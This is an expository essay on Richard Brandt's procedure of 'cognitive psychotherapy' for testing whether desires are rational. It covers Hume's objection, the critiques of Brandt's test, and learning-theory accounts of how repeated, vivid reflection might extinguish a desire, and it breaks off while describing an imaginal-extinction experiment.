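# Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy: testing desires by repeated, vivid reflection on the facts

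## Can facts show that a desire is mistaken?

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American moral philosopher Richard Brandt set out a procedure for criticising desires, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy". A person reflects on the relevant facts about something they want, repeatedly and as vividly as they can, and the desire either persists or fades. Brandt hoped the procedure could do most of what moral philosophers had used the word "good" to do. His proposal is one of the full-information theories, which define what is good for a person as what that person would want if they had all the relevant information. These theories all require facts to bear on desires, but a famous argument of David Hume's seems to show that facts can't bear on the desires that matter most.

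### Wanting a thing for its own sake

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. This covers both instrumental and intrinsic desires. In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, a survey of the view that well-being consists in getting what one wants, Chris Heathwood gives the example of a woman who wants snow to fall in the mountains only because she has a ski trip coming up. Her desire for snow is instrumental because she wants it as a means to something else. If she wants to ski for its own sake, that desire is intrinsic.

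Facts easily remove the first desire. When she learns that the trip is off, she stops caring about the snow, and nobody has to argue with her about what is worth wanting. She wanted snow only because she believed it would get her good skiing, and that belief was false.

Brandt had a test for sorting desires into the two kinds. James Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, quotes it from an address Brandt gave in 1970. An intrinsic desire is one that would persist if the person put out of mind every thought about the thing's probable consequences, and indeed every thought about it that is not part of the very concept of it. Put the consequences of snow out of mind and the woman has no further use for it, but she still wants to ski. (Brandt's own word is "valence", which covers aversions as well as desires, since people also shrink from some things for their own sake and from others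 because of what they lead to.)

The test concerns what sustains a desire now, regardless of how the desire began. Donald Hubin imagines someone who has so often enjoyed a cool drink after turning on a tap that she now wants to turn on taps for its own sake. Her desire began as a desire for a means, but it is now intrinsic because no current belief about drinks supports it.

Brandt aimed his theory at intrinsic desires without fully explaining why. Sennett suggests that they are the hard case, because almost everyone already accepts that facts can change instrumental desires, and a method that worked on intrinsic desires would also work on the rest.

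### Hume's challenge

They are the hard case for a reason that goes back to Hume. In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), he gave two arguments against the old view that reason and passion are in combat and that the virtuous person is the one whose reason wins.

Hume understood reasoning as the discovery of relations among ideas and connections of cause and effect. Learning that one thing causes another doesn't motivate anyone who is indifferent to both. The impulse to act must come from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning then only directs it towards the causes of the pleasure and away from the causes of the pain. Since only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, reason can't oppose a passion any more than it can start one. Hume therefore wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

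Hume's other argument, which bears hardest on Brandt, is about truth. A belief can be contrary to reason because it represents the world as being some way, and the world may not be that way. Hume thought that a passion represents nothing. Being angry no more refers to some further object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does, so the facts cannot contradict it. A passion can be "unreasonable" only in two derivative senses, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist or when it leads a person to choose means that won't achieve the end. Even then, he added, the fault lies in the judgement, not the passion. Without a false judgement, it is not contrary to reason for someone to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger, or their own lesser good to what they admit is their greater.

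Hume allowed that facts can do a good deal to correct desires. He wrote that he might long for a fruit because he thinks it tastes excellent, and that the longing stops when someone convinces him it doesn't. Wanting to eat a fruit isn't obviously wanting a means to anything, but people want things under a description, and the description can be wrong even when they have no further goal in view. So even on Hume's own terms, facts can correct some desires that look intrinsic. But his point still applies to the liking for delicious tastes that lies behind the longing. The correction leaves that liking unchanged, and it is hard to see which fact could show that it is mistaken.

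Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, describes the form this argument still takes. If reason only works out how to reach ends, then two people with different ultimate values could each keep them despite any amount of evidence, without any defect of reason.

### From what people want to what they would want

Many philosophers and economists have wanted to explain a person's good in terms of desire. On the simplest theory of this kind, what is good for a person is getting what they want. This theory is attractive partly because it is hard to believe that one could benefit a person by giving her things that do not appeal to her and never will, a point Heathwood takes from Railton.

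The skier is already a problem for the simple theory. If it snows after she has cancelled her trip, she gets something she wanted but is no better off. The usual solution is to count only intrinsic desires, but this doesn't address ignorance. Heathwood describes a man who longs for a slice of cherry pie, not knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. He wants the pie for its own sake, but he would be much better off without it.

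The standard response is to change which desires count. On an informed-desire theory, what is good for a person is what they would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the facts. The man with the allergy would presumably no longer want the pie if he knew what it would do to him. These facts exclude facts about value, because otherwise the definition would assume what it is meant to explain.

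Heathwood himself argues that the simple theory can handle the pie case without so large a change. Eating the pie is good in itself for the man, to the extent that he wants it, but it is bad for him overall because it frustrates many of his other desires, such as his desire not to be ill. That seems right about the pie, but the reply works less obviously for a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. An orphan who has trained as a monk from the earliest age is offered the choice of staying or of working outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of the other two lives. He may never regret it, and staying may frustrate nothing that he ever comes to want. The worry is that he formed his preference without understanding the alternatives, and to express that worry in terms of desire, one apparently has to ask what he would have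 wanted if he had understood them.

Henry Sidgwick had already worked through most of this in his Victorian treatise *Methods of Ethics*. He began with a drinker who enjoys champagne that is sure to disagree with him. The drinker knows the consequences, but the bad effects, "though fore-seen are not fore-felt". Sidgwick therefore tied the desirable to what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual", of what having it would be like. He defined a person's good on the whole as what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw the consequences of every course open to them and adequately realised those consequences in imagination. He specified "now" because some conduct changes people so that they come to prefer their lesser good and never regret it, and he did not want a lifetime of piggish contentment to count as proof that someone had chosen well.

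Sidgwick liked this definition because it made a person's good an ideal, something people often fail to want, while remaining "entirely interpretable in terms of fact", with no separate judgement of value. But he thought it closer to common sense to say that the calm desire for one's own good has authority over other desires, and therefore implicitly contains a dictate of reason. Brandt adopted the factual approach that Sidgwick had set out but not accepted.

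Other philosophers proposed similar accounts around the same time. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), identified a person's good with the plan of life they would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts, including what it would be like to carry the plan out. Railton instead appealed to what a fully informed and rational version of a person would want the actual, uninformed person to want. Xuanpu Zhuang disputed this account nearly forty years later in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (2025).

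### Brandt's project

Brandt developed his version over about sixteen years. In *Moral Philosophy and The Analysis of Language*, a lecture at the University of Kansas, Brandt (1963) called a preference rational for a person if they would adopt it in a normal frame of mind, with all the available relevant knowledge vividly in mind and no mistakes of logic. He gave the idea its first formal definitions in his 1970 address, "Rational Desires". He then gave the John Locke Lectures at Oxford in 1974–75, listed as "Psychology and the Criticism of Desires and Morality" in the University of Oxford's *John Locke Lecturers in Philosophy since 1950*. He published the book in 1979.

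Brandt's 1963 lecture already contains at least the outline of his answer to Hume. He imagined a critic who says that any basic value is possible, so no attitude could be the one that every knowledgeable person would hold. Brandt replied that the critic was confusing logical possibility with causal possibility. The idea of a fully informed person who wants a particular thing may involve no contradiction, but it may still be causally impossible for human beings, given how their preferences form, to know all the facts and go on wanting it.

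Brandt offered one example, the preference for having good things sooner. Suppose a person would choose A over B if both were available today. Would they switch to B merely because A would come later, if every practical difference (the risk of dying in the meantime, the unpleasantness of waiting) had been evened out? Brandt thought that a person with the facts vividly in mind would not. He argued that people are drawn to an experience by its quality as they conceive it, and that a date has no quality. On his account, those who prefer the nearer good find the later one harder to imagine, or forget that they themselves will be the ones enjoying it. The argument depends heavily on the premise that only the conceived quality of an experience attracts anyone, which Brandt said he was inclined to accept. A person who pictures next week vividly and still cares about having things sooner would be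 a counterexample. Whether such people exist is a question for psychology, and Brandt conceded in the same passage that not much was known. This partly explains the title of the Oxford lectures, and why almost a hundred pages of the book, by Sennett's count, cover psychological research and the practice of psychotherapy.

Most of the 1963 lecture is instead about the meaning of moral words. Many philosophers of the time believed that one should find out what "good" and "right" mean in ordinary English before asking what is good or right. Brandt thought this would achieve little, because most people have no definite meaning in mind when they ask whether some sacrifice would be a good thing. A philosopher might reply that a meaning is implicit in how people reason, but a philosopher who infers the meaning from their reasoning can't then use it to correct that reasoning. Meanings probably also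 vary between speakers. For example, a believer who settles moral questions by searching scripture may not share an atheist's concept of obligation.

Suppose the analysis succeeded. Someone who knows every fact that might affect their preference prefers one concert programme to another, and a critic tells them that the other would be "better" in the ordinary sense of the word. If being better is an empirical fact, the listener has already taken it into account. If the critic's claim adds only the influence of an approving word, then letting it decide would mean following the word and ignoring the facts. "Better" might instead refer to a non-empirical fact, but Brandt dismissed this possibility in a sentence because he could not tell what such a fact would be. Philosophers who believe in such facts will think he dismissed it too quickly.

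Brandt offered what he called a reforming definition of "good", not a report of what the word means. He proposed that people stop using the old word for serious purposes and say "rationally desired" instead. Sennett identifies two claims in support of this proposal. The first is that any identifiable point people make with "good", at least in the uses philosophers care about, could also be made with "rationally desired" and no value word. The second is that talk of rational desire lets people say some further things that "good" is too imprecise to express. Brandt had set a condition for success in 1963. If people got used to the new concepts and still wanted to ask the old questions in the old words, something would be wrong with the replacement. Philosophers dispute whether his own replacement meets that condition. It would turn the question of whether fame is good for a certain person into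 the question of whether that person's desire for fame would survive a certain kind of reflection. That is a question about a human mind, which evidence could in principle settle.

The test itself fits in a sentence. A desire is rational, in Brandt's sense, if it would survive, or be produced by, repeated and maximally vivid reflection on all the relevant available facts at appropriate times. (The name "cognitive psychotherapy" is unlucky, since Brandt did not mean the clinical treatment called cognitive therapy.)

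Brandt's test is compatible with Hume's view that desires cannot be true or false. Brandt also agreed with Hume that belief alone never moves anyone to act. He asked whether an intrinsic desire would survive repeated, vivid reflection on the facts. The skier may already know about the cold, the queues and the knee injuries. If she would stop wanting to ski after going over them often and vividly enough, at the right moments, her desire is irrational in Brandt's sense, even though she never believed anything untrue.

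## What the procedure requires and what it forbids

Brandt's one-sentence test leaves a good deal open, and he spent several pages of *A Theory of the Good and the Right* explaining its phrases one at a time. For example, a cellist wants to be famous, and would still want it if fame brought her no money or better engagements, so her desire is intrinsic.

### Which facts count

Brandt called information available if it belongs to the scientific knowledge of the day, or if publicly available evidence supports it by the ordinary standards of logic. He also included whatever people could support with evidence that known scientific procedures could now obtain. The man who longs for cherry pie doesn't know about his allergy, and perhaps his doctor doesn't either, but the allergy counts as available because a test would show it. For the cellist, the available facts include what well-known soloists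 say about their lives and what she would learn if she asked them. Whether anyone will play her recordings in two hundred years is not available, however much it would matter to her.

Brandt's test uses only facts that science can currently establish. *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on Brandt, raises this limit as a problem, since it seems that any truth ought to be able to count against a desire. Brandt probably set the limit because he wanted a kind of criticism that people could carry out, and nobody can reflect on a fact that nobody can establish. As a result, the verdict on a desire depends on when the test is done. In 1900 no accepted science linked smoking to lung cancer. Doctors could arguably have found the link by comparing death rates, which would make it available even then, but they had no way to find out how smoke damages DNA.

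Brandt wrote that a rational desire can confront "awareness of the truth", but he counted justified beliefs as available information, and some of these are false, even in accepted science. A desire could therefore fail his test because of an error that every expert of the day shared.

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, the philosopher Adrian Piper explains that Brandt called an act or desire objectively rational if it takes account of all the available and relevant information, and subjectively rational if it takes account of everything that the person's own evidence supports at the time. If the man with the allergy has had no symptoms, ordering the pie may be subjectively rational, but it is not objectively rational. The subjective standard depends on what his evidence supports, not on what he happens to believe. If his lips swelled the last time he ate cherries and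 he thought nothing of it, he may fail that standard too. Cognitive psychotherapy uses the objective standard, since it draws on all the available information.

Most available facts have nothing to do with the cellist. Brandt called a fact relevant if thinking of it would affect the person's desires, provided that the effect depended on the thought's content and was not one the thought would have on any desire. He added this second condition because the first alone lets in too much. Suppose someone recites multiplication tables for five minutes whenever he thinks of having a martini. He may well come to want martinis less, but this doesn't show that anything was wrong with wanting them, because the same treatment would discourage any desire. The thought has to be about the thing desired, for example its likely effects, what kind of thing it is, or how much the person would like it if it happened.

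Several facts about fame could meet these conditions for the cellist. Strangers would interrupt her dinners. Many of the people who knew her name would never have heard her play. She felt flat the morning after her one television appearance. The likely effects of fame count even though her desire isn't based on them, because Brandt claims that dwelling on what a thing leads to can cause a person to want it more or less for its own sake.

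It is sometimes unclear whether the procedure allows a thought. An ambitious person might think, "Nobody will remember any of this in a thousand years." This thought is about the likely effects of her fame, and it affects her through its content, but it might weaken almost any ambition. Brandt's wording seems to exclude it for that reason, though some people would say that an ambitious person should think about exactly this.

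Piper objects that this account of relevance is circular because it defines relevant information as information that affects the desire. She imagines wanting alcoholic oblivion and remaining unmoved by what she has read in a medical journal about the liver. On Brandt's account, those facts don't bear on whether her desire is rational, so nobody can accuse her of failing to take relevant information seriously.

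The objection is partly right. Brandt's criterion concerns what would happen if the person properly thought about the facts, and reading a journal article once falls far short of that, so he can still criticise a drinker who has merely read about the damage. The circularity doesn't change the verdict either, because including a fact that would never move the desire makes no difference. But if the drinker reflects as thoroughly as anyone could and still wants oblivion, Brandt has to say that the state of her liver is irrelevant. That is a strange use of "irrelevant", and it shows how completely he let each person's psychology decide which facts are relevant.

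### How the person reflects

For Brandt, a person represents a fact "in an ideally vivid way" when she has it at the focus of attention, with maximal vividness and detail, and without any hesitation or doubt about its truth. This definition is partly circular, and philosophers disagree about what vividness is. The other requirements are clearer. The cellist has to picture a particular dinner with her daughter, a stranger pulling up a chair, and the conversation they then don't have, rather than just agree that fame takes away some of people's privacy. If the evidence supports only a probability, she presumably has to have no doubt about that probability.

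Piper quotes Brandt's admission that people choosing between actions can't hold all the features of the alternatives adequately in mind at once, and so always fall short of ideal rationality. This limit matters less when a person examines a single desire, because she can consider the facts one at a time over many occasions.

Brandt said that nobody can, or needs to, be precise about how many occasions of reflection are required. If several reflections have no effect, he thought it reasonable to infer that more would do no better. If they have some effect, the relevant level is the asymptote, which the desire would approach if the number of reflections increased without limit. Suppose the strength of the cellist's desire could be measured and began at 10. If it fell to 8, then 7, then 6.5, then 6.25, it would be levelling off at 6, and she would still want fame, but somewhat less than before.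 If it fell to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, it would be approaching zero. Nobody can measure desires like this, so one has to extrapolate from a few reflections. The extrapolation can be wrong, since a desire might hold steady through ten reflections and weaken at the fiftieth.

Brandt's remaining condition is that the reflection should come "at an appropriate time", meaning when it would do most to set off the processes by which people unlearn a response. His example is a smoker thinking about the harm smoking does. One good time is just after inhaling, when the thought may spoil the pleasure. Others are when he wants a cigarette or is thinking of lighting one, and when he is having thoughts that make smoking seem exciting, so that he comes to connect them with a less glamorous picture. Brandt added that reflection at other times might not be useless, provided the person is thinking about the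 outcome in question. For the cellist, the appropriate times would be when she is reading a magazine profile of a rival or daydreaming about an ovation.

### What Brandt ruled out

Brandt required the person to reflect without the influence of anyone's prestige, evaluative language, extrinsic reward or punishment, or artificially induced feelings such as relaxation. He called this "value-free reflection".

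The cellist's old teacher, whom she reveres, thinks fame is vulgar. If she stops wanting fame because of his contempt, the change doesn't count. It also doesn't count if she talks herself out of the desire by repeating that fame is vain and childish, if her husband promises her a holiday for giving it up, or if a therapist teaches her to feel calm whenever she thinks of being unknown.

Sennett says these factors are excluded because each could carry someone's values into the process. If the procedure let people tell the cellist that fame is bad, its result would partly reflect their views about what is good, and Brandt wanted the procedure to explain what is good. The martini case suggests a further reason, which applies most clearly to reward and punishment. A large enough bribe or a painful enough shock could change nearly any desire, whatever the facts about its object, so we would learn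 nothing about a particular desire from seeing it change this way.

Brandt's ban on the influence of prestige is harder to apply than it looks. Most people believe that smoking causes cancer because doctors have told them so, and Brandt can hardly have meant to exclude what they learned that way. He needs to distinguish trusting an expert as a source of evidence from wanting what an admired person wants. The distinction is sound, but the two influences may be impossible to separate when a smoker talks to his doctor.

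Norman Daniels, whom Sennett cites, thought the procedure was too weak. It excludes expert psychotherapy, drugs and training by reward, so some mistaken desires will survive because reflection can't remove them. Daniels suggested using more powerful techniques on desires that are clearly mistaken. But Brandt uses the procedure itself to decide which desires are mistaken, so Daniels's suggestion would need a different standard to identify them.

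Piper denies that the reflection is value-free, because it favours thinking over intuition and emotion, and self-scrutiny over spontaneity. She doesn't consider this a fault, since she thinks any rational discussion involves such values. Brandt could accept her point without giving up much, because he only needs to keep judgements about fame out of the cellist's reflection. His preference for reflective people is a reason for choosing this test over others, but it doesn't determine whether the cellist's desire will pass.

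### The verdict

With all its clauses in place, the test reads:

A person's desire is rational if and only if it would survive, or be produced by, the person's repeated reflection on all the available information relevant to it. The reflection must be ideally vivid, take place at appropriate times, and be free from the influence of prestige, evaluative language, reward, punishment or artificially induced feelings.

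Each verdict holds for only one person, so the cellist's desire might be rational while a colleague's identical desire is irrational. The words "or would be produced by" cover desires she doesn't have yet. As she keeps thinking about fame, she might come to want the respect of a few players whose judgement she trusts, and that new desire would be rational too.

Brandt stressed that no desire follows logically from the facts that support it. The facts cause it to persist, sometimes with the help of other desires. He added in a note that a desire is irrational if it needs the support of another irrational desire. If the cellist would go on wanting fame only because she wants to outshine her sister, and that desire would not survive reflection, then her desire for fame is also irrational.

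As Piper points out, Brandt meant that surviving reflection is what makes a desire rational, although one could read the test as a way of recognising which desires are rational on other grounds. A desire's content affects its rationality only by affecting whether the desire survives.

Brandt noticed that if "would" is read loosely, nearly every liking people have learned could count as irrational. In a passage that Piper quotes, he mentions a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother, either of which could conceivably weaken if a person kept reminding herself how she acquired it and how it differs from what she originally enjoyed. He answered that a desire is irrational only to the extent that repeated reflection "would actually diminish it". This makes irrationality a matter of degree, so the cellist's desire, which settles at 6, is partly irrational, though the simple schema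 doesn't show this.

Piper replies that "would actually" is no improvement, because what would happen under certain conditions is still hypothetical. That seems too quick, since any bridge could conceivably collapse under a lorry, but few would, and engineers can often tell which. The serious problem is that comparable evidence about a person's desires is hard to get.

Shope (1978), in *Rawls, Brandt, and the Definition of Rational Desires*, objected to using such conditionals in the definition. He compared desires to a belief that someone forms out of prejudice and that evidence later supports. The belief becomes rational only once the person has the evidence, even if that evidence would have supported it earlier. If the cellist picked up her ambition from advertisements and has never thought about it, Brandt may still have to call it rational because it would survive reflection she has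 never carried out. Shope preferred to look at how little the relevant factors currently influence the desire. Brandt can reply that he was assessing whether the desire could withstand the facts, not how well she has thought about it. The ordinary word "rational" covers both, so they are easy to confuse.

### The 1970 and 1979 wordings

Brandt had earlier defined rational desires in terms of irrational ones. In his 1970 address, as Sennett quotes it, he defined an irrational desire as one that the person would lose "in the presence of vivid awareness of knowable propositions", and a rational desire as one that is not irrational. "Rational" here works like "permitted", since Brandt explained that he meant only that it is not irrational to have such a desire, not that it would be irrational to lack it.

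Brandt changed the definition in other ways too. By 1972, in a passage that Shope quotes, he was writing of people who "repeatedly brought to mind" the knowable facts, with full belief and maximal vividness. The 1979 definition replaced knowable facts with available information and added the condition about timing. It also defined "rational" separately, using the new words "or be produced by". Sennett thinks this only disguises the dependence of "rational" on "irrational", and he points out that Brandt makes the dependence explicit again a few pages later.

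Both versions sort every intrinsic desire into one of two classes, and Sennett finds no argument for that. He suggests three classes instead. Desires that reflection would alter are irrational, those it would create or strengthen are rational, and those it would not affect are non-rational. A liking for vanilla over chocolate would probably belong in the last class, since it sounds odd to call that liking rational.

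But Brandt had a reason to want only two categories, rational and irrational. If plain likings were non-rational, his replacement for "good" would no longer cover the vanilla ice cream that someone just likes. Sennett also worries that there may be no rational desires at all, only desires that are irrational to have and desires that are not. This worry has more force against the 1970 wording, since the 1979 definition at least allows for facts to support a desire when reflecting on them would produce it. Even under the 1979 definition, though, a desire that the facts would merely leave alone counts as rational just as much as one they would create.

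### Is the line arbitrary?

Sennett objects most sharply to how Brandt chose which aids to reflection to allow. Brandt said he wanted only the influence of facts and logic, but repetition, vividness and good timing are neither. People can appreciate information properly, when forming a belief for instance, without going over it repeatedly at carefully chosen moments. If Brandt may keep these aids because reflection doesn't work well without them, it is hard to see why he may not keep relaxation for the same reason. Sennett grants that the aids Brandt kept may be less objectionable, since they don't seem to depend on anyone's prior values, but he finds no argument that the procedure needs them and can do without the others.

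The therapies that Brandt drew on make this problem worse. Sennett mentions relaxation therapy and imaging therapy, which both combine facts with self-induced relaxation or hypnosis, on the hypothesis that people take in information about their desires more readily when physically relaxed. If a patient loses a craving after such a treatment, nobody can tell how much of the change the facts caused.

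Brandt's best reply starts from the martini example and distinguishes influences whose effect depends on the facts about the desired thing from influences that would have their effect whatever the facts were. Repetition and vividness mostly belong to the first kind, because neither consistently strengthens or weakens desire. If the cellist reflects vividly and often on what it is like to play chamber music with friends, she may well want it more. A bribe, by contrast, always pushes towards whatever the briber wants. Brandt can also explain why desire needs these aids when belief doesn't. He was looking for what a person would want if the information registered fully, and Sidgwick's champagne drinker already believes everything he needs to know about the morning after without its having fully registered.

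However, this reply doesn't justify every exclusion on the list. Relaxation that only helps a person concentrate doesn't push their desires in a particular direction either. Brandt has good grounds to exclude relaxation when a therapist uses the calm feeling itself to displace a fear, because the feeling would then reduce the fear whatever the facts are. But those grounds don't apply to a quiet room and a few deep breaths before the cellist starts thinking.

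Timing is a bigger problem, and Sennett is right about it. Brandt picked the moments for their power to break down a response. Someone who pictured the inside of her stomach in detail at every mouthful might soon lose her pleasure in food. The thought is true, it is about eating, and it works through its content, yet few people would conclude that there was something wrong with enjoying dinner. Brandt can reply that the procedure covers all the relevant facts, so she must also dwell on the taste and the company. But his account of the appropriate time concerns only the unlearning of responses, and he gave no rule for timing the favourable facts so that they have an equal chance of influencing her.

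Therapies that combine reflection with relaxation or hypnosis are a bigger problem for Brandt's evidence than for his definition. He can insist that whether a desire is rational depends only on what unaided reflection would do to it. If unaided reflection did very little, his definition would still make sense, but hardly any desire would be irrational, and success with relaxed or hypnotised patients would not help identify the few that were.

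Brandt's later account puts less weight on technique. In "The Rational Criticism of Preferences", in Fehige and Wessels's collection *Preferences* (1998), he tied the criticism of a preference to defects in how the person acquired it. He listed seven, including an inadequate representation of the facts, the influence of a temporary state and a generalisation from abnormal cases. On this account, a person has rationally criticised a preference if reflecting on such defects changes it. The purpose of vividness is then clear, since it corrects an inadequate representation. The account also lets Brandt respond to the case of the woman who can no longer enjoy her food, because she lost the pleasure without finding any defect in how she acquired it.

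## How repeated reflection is supposed to change a desire

Brandt expected some desires to fade under reflection because of how he thought people acquire them. He relied on learning theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people learn responses to things through experience. A boy who learned to dislike something because of what used to accompany it might lose the dislike through later experience. Brandt also claimed that thinking about the facts can have the same effect as the later experience.

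### How a scolding becomes an aversion

In the classic experiment, which goes back to Pavlov, an animal hears a tone shortly before it gets food or an electric shock. After enough pairings, it responds to the tone alone. Dunsmoor and Phelps (2015), who review research on how such responses fade, call the tone the conditional stimulus and the food or shock the unconditional stimulus. Simpler terms are "cue" for the tone and "outcome" for the food or shock.

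In the chapter *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, Piper describes three ways Brandt thought people acquire valences. In classical conditioning, something neutral repeatedly occurs with something innately pleasant or unpleasant, and the person comes to respond to both in the same way. In direct conditioning, the thought of something the person already enjoys repeatedly occurs with something unpleasant, and the person starts to shrink from the thing they enjoyed. In generalisation, a learned response spreads to similar things, and the closer the resemblance, the stronger the response.

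One of Piper's examples is a child who comes to associate playing with his parents' disapproval. Suppose a boy's father shouts at him whenever he plays noisily. The boy likes playing but hates the shouting, and after some months the mere thought of a noisy game makes him uneasy. The unease spreads to quieter games, and more weakly to jokes and holidays. Because he now avoids games, he has few chances to play without being shouted at and so unlearn the response. Thirty years later his father is dead and he knows perfectly well that nobody will punish him for playing, but he still stiffens when his daughter brings out a board game.

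His aversion is intrinsic by Brandt's test, because it would persist if he put every thought of consequences out of his mind. Piper writes that Brandt would call it irrational because it falsely presupposes a general connection between play and punishment. The man no longer believes in that connection, but his aversion has remained. Piper's wording therefore makes the aversion sound too much like a mistaken belief, which Hume had already allowed that facts can correct.

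Responses can outlast beliefs in this way, at least for a short time. In *Ventromedial prefrontal cortex activity during extinction recall suggests successful extinction learning*, Lyons, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 28 students mild shocks while they looked at certain letters of the alphabet, then asked them to imagine one of those letters while no shocks came. The students put the chance of a shock at close to 0%, but they still reported more fear of that letter than of one never paired with a shock, and their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was also higher. Brandt needs cases like this, where a person has the facts right but still has the old response.

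### How thinking could undo it

In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper also lists three ways Brandt thought valences weaken. In counterconditioning, the cue starts to occur with an outcome of the opposite kind. In inhibition, which most psychologists call extinction, the old outcome stops following the cue and the response fades. In discrimination, the person attends to the differences between one thing and others that resemble it, and the response narrows. Piper considers discrimination the most important of the three for Brandt's argument.

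The man with the board game could use all of them just by thinking. When his daughter asks him to play and he feels the familiar reluctance, he pictures himself playing on the floor with her and nobody getting angry. This is inhibition, because the thought of play occurs without the outcome that used to follow it. He might also use discrimination by remembering that his father worked nights and that the flat had thin walls, and noticing how little that has to do with a Sunday afternoon in his own house. If he dwells on how much his daughter laughs when he loses, he is using counterconditioning, which pairs play with something he likes.

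Piper doubts that reflecting on a desire's origins would have this effect. A rich man who remembers his childhood poverty may want wealth even more, because the memory lets him congratulate himself on how far he has come. She adds that Brandt describes reflection as "verbal self-stimulation" but doesn't explain how words come to connect with emotion, desire and memory.

She is right about origins, because learning theory gives no reason to expect that knowing where a response came from will weaken it. A person unlearns a response by meeting the cue without the outcome, but remembering how he acquired an aversion can easily bring back both. If the man relives his father's shouting every time he thinks of games, he is pairing the two again. *Mental imagery can generate and regulate acquired differential fear conditioned reactivity* (Greening, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports effects in both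 directions. The shouting and the harmless Sunday game are both facts, and Brandt gave no rule for dividing the man's attention between them.

Brandt's test also covers desires that reflection would produce. Piper argues that if desires are settled dispositions, only habituation can form them, not exposure to facts. A desire that reflection did produce would have to be a passing event. Her argument seems to overlook that the reflection is repeated. If the man pictures his daughter's pleasure in the game on thirty different evenings and comes to look forward to it, the repeated reflection has habituated him.

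### Repetition in numbers

A simple formula shows why one reminder would not be enough. It comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, and it is an aid to understanding Brandt's idea, not a part of his theory. For a single cue, the rule is

ΔV = k(λ − V)

V is the current strength of the association, and ΔV is its change on one trial, meaning one occurrence of the cue. λ (lambda) is the strength the outcome can support, and k is a learning rate between 0 and 1. Each trial closes a fixed fraction of the gap between V and λ.

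When the outcome stops coming, λ is zero. Each trial then removes the fraction k of whatever strength is left, so an association that starts at V₀ has the strength V₀(1−k)ⁿ after n trials. If each reflection counts as one trial, the strength falls like this:

| Reflections | Strength left if k = 0.2 | Strength left if k = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% |
| 3 | 51% | 22% |
| 5 | 33% | 8% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.6% |

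If k is 0.2, a man who tried reflection once would still have four fifths of his aversion and might reasonably conclude that reflection doesn't work. After ten attempts, he would have about a ninth of his original aversion.

Vividness might act by raising k. A half-hearted thought about the game might remove a tenth of the aversion and a fully vivid one a third. This is a natural guess, but it has an odd consequence for Brandt's definition. He judged a desire by its asymptote, not by how fast it got there. When λ isn't zero, the rule gives

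Vₙ = λ + (V₀ − λ)(1−k)ⁿ

and as n grows the last term vanishes for any k above zero. The cellist's desire for fame, which fell from 10 to 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25, follows this formula exactly with λ = 6 and k = 0.5. With k = 0.1 she would need many more evenings, and she would still end at 6. So if vividness only speeds up learning, someone who reflects dully gets the same verdict in the end, and the words "ideally vivid" in the definition do nothing except save time.

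Brandt presumably wanted more from vividness than that. In this model, vividness could affect the verdict if dull thoughts had a k of exactly zero, so that no number of them would move the desire. It could also affect the verdict by changing λ, for instance if the cellist had never properly registered how unpleasant the interrupted dinners would be.

A k of zero would also describe a case that Brandt acknowledged. In a passage that Sennett quotes, Brandt wrote that some valences may resist "extinction by inhibition and anything else" because the person learned them so firmly at an early age. Such valences count as rational by his definition.

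### Why the moment matters

On this theory, reflection has no effect unless the cue is present. Suppose the man reads an article about the benefits of play without thinking of any game he might join. His association between games and unease is not active, so the article cannot weaken it. This is why Brandt wanted the smoker to think about the harm while inhaling or reaching for the packet.

Edna Foa and Michael Kozak made a stronger claim in their emotional processing theory, that new information changes a fear only if the person is feeling the fear strongly enough at the time. The evidence for this is weak. Monzel, Agren and colleagues (2025), in *Propositional Thought Is Sufficient for Imaginal Extinction*, cite a meta-analysis that found no clear link between how much emotion patients felt during treatment and how well they did afterwards. *The impact of extinction timing on pre-extinction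 arousal* reports a similar laboratory finding, that how aroused people said they were just before extinction did not predict how much fear returned in their later ratings, although there was a trend in one of the skin measurements. So the man probably needs to have the game in mind, but he may not need to be dreading it.

Appetites may work differently from fears, which matters because Brandt's theory is mostly about things people want. Dunsmoor and Phelps concentrate almost entirely on fear because so many recent advances have come from studying it. When a frightened person imagines the feared thing and nothing bad happens, the expected outcome is missing, whereas imagining something one craves is itself a little rewarding. Andrade and May, who helped develop a theory of how cravings grow from intrusive thoughts, argue that such images give momentary pleasure and then make the person more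 aware of what she lacks. A smoker who follows Brandt's advice and reflects at the moment of craving may therefore end up wanting the cigarette more if he pictures it more vividly than the damaged lung. For appetites, Brandt seems to need counterconditioning, since just picturing the thing and waiting would not remove the reward.

### Can imagining a thing replace meeting it?

Most research on extinction exposes people or animals to the real cue. Brandt's procedure has people imagine the cue instead, so it depends on imagined cues working as well as real ones, or nearly as well. He had little direct evidence for this in 1979, but there is now some.

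The best-known experiment is by Reddan, Wager and Schiller (2018), in *Attenuating Neural Threat Expression with Imagination*. Schiller's institution, Mount Sinai, describes the design in its press release *New Research Suggests Your Imagination Really Can Set You Free From Fear* (2018). Sixty-eight people heard two sounds, one of which came with an uncomfortable electric shock. The researchers then divided them at random into three groups. One group heard the sounds again without shocks, which is the usual way to extinguish a fear. Another group imagined the sounds as well as they could. A control group imagined birdsong and falling rain, to check whether imagining anything at all changed people's reactions. Everyone then received four shocks without warning, to revive the fear, and heard the real sounds again. Throughout, the researchers scanned the participants' brains and recorded their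 skin conductance.

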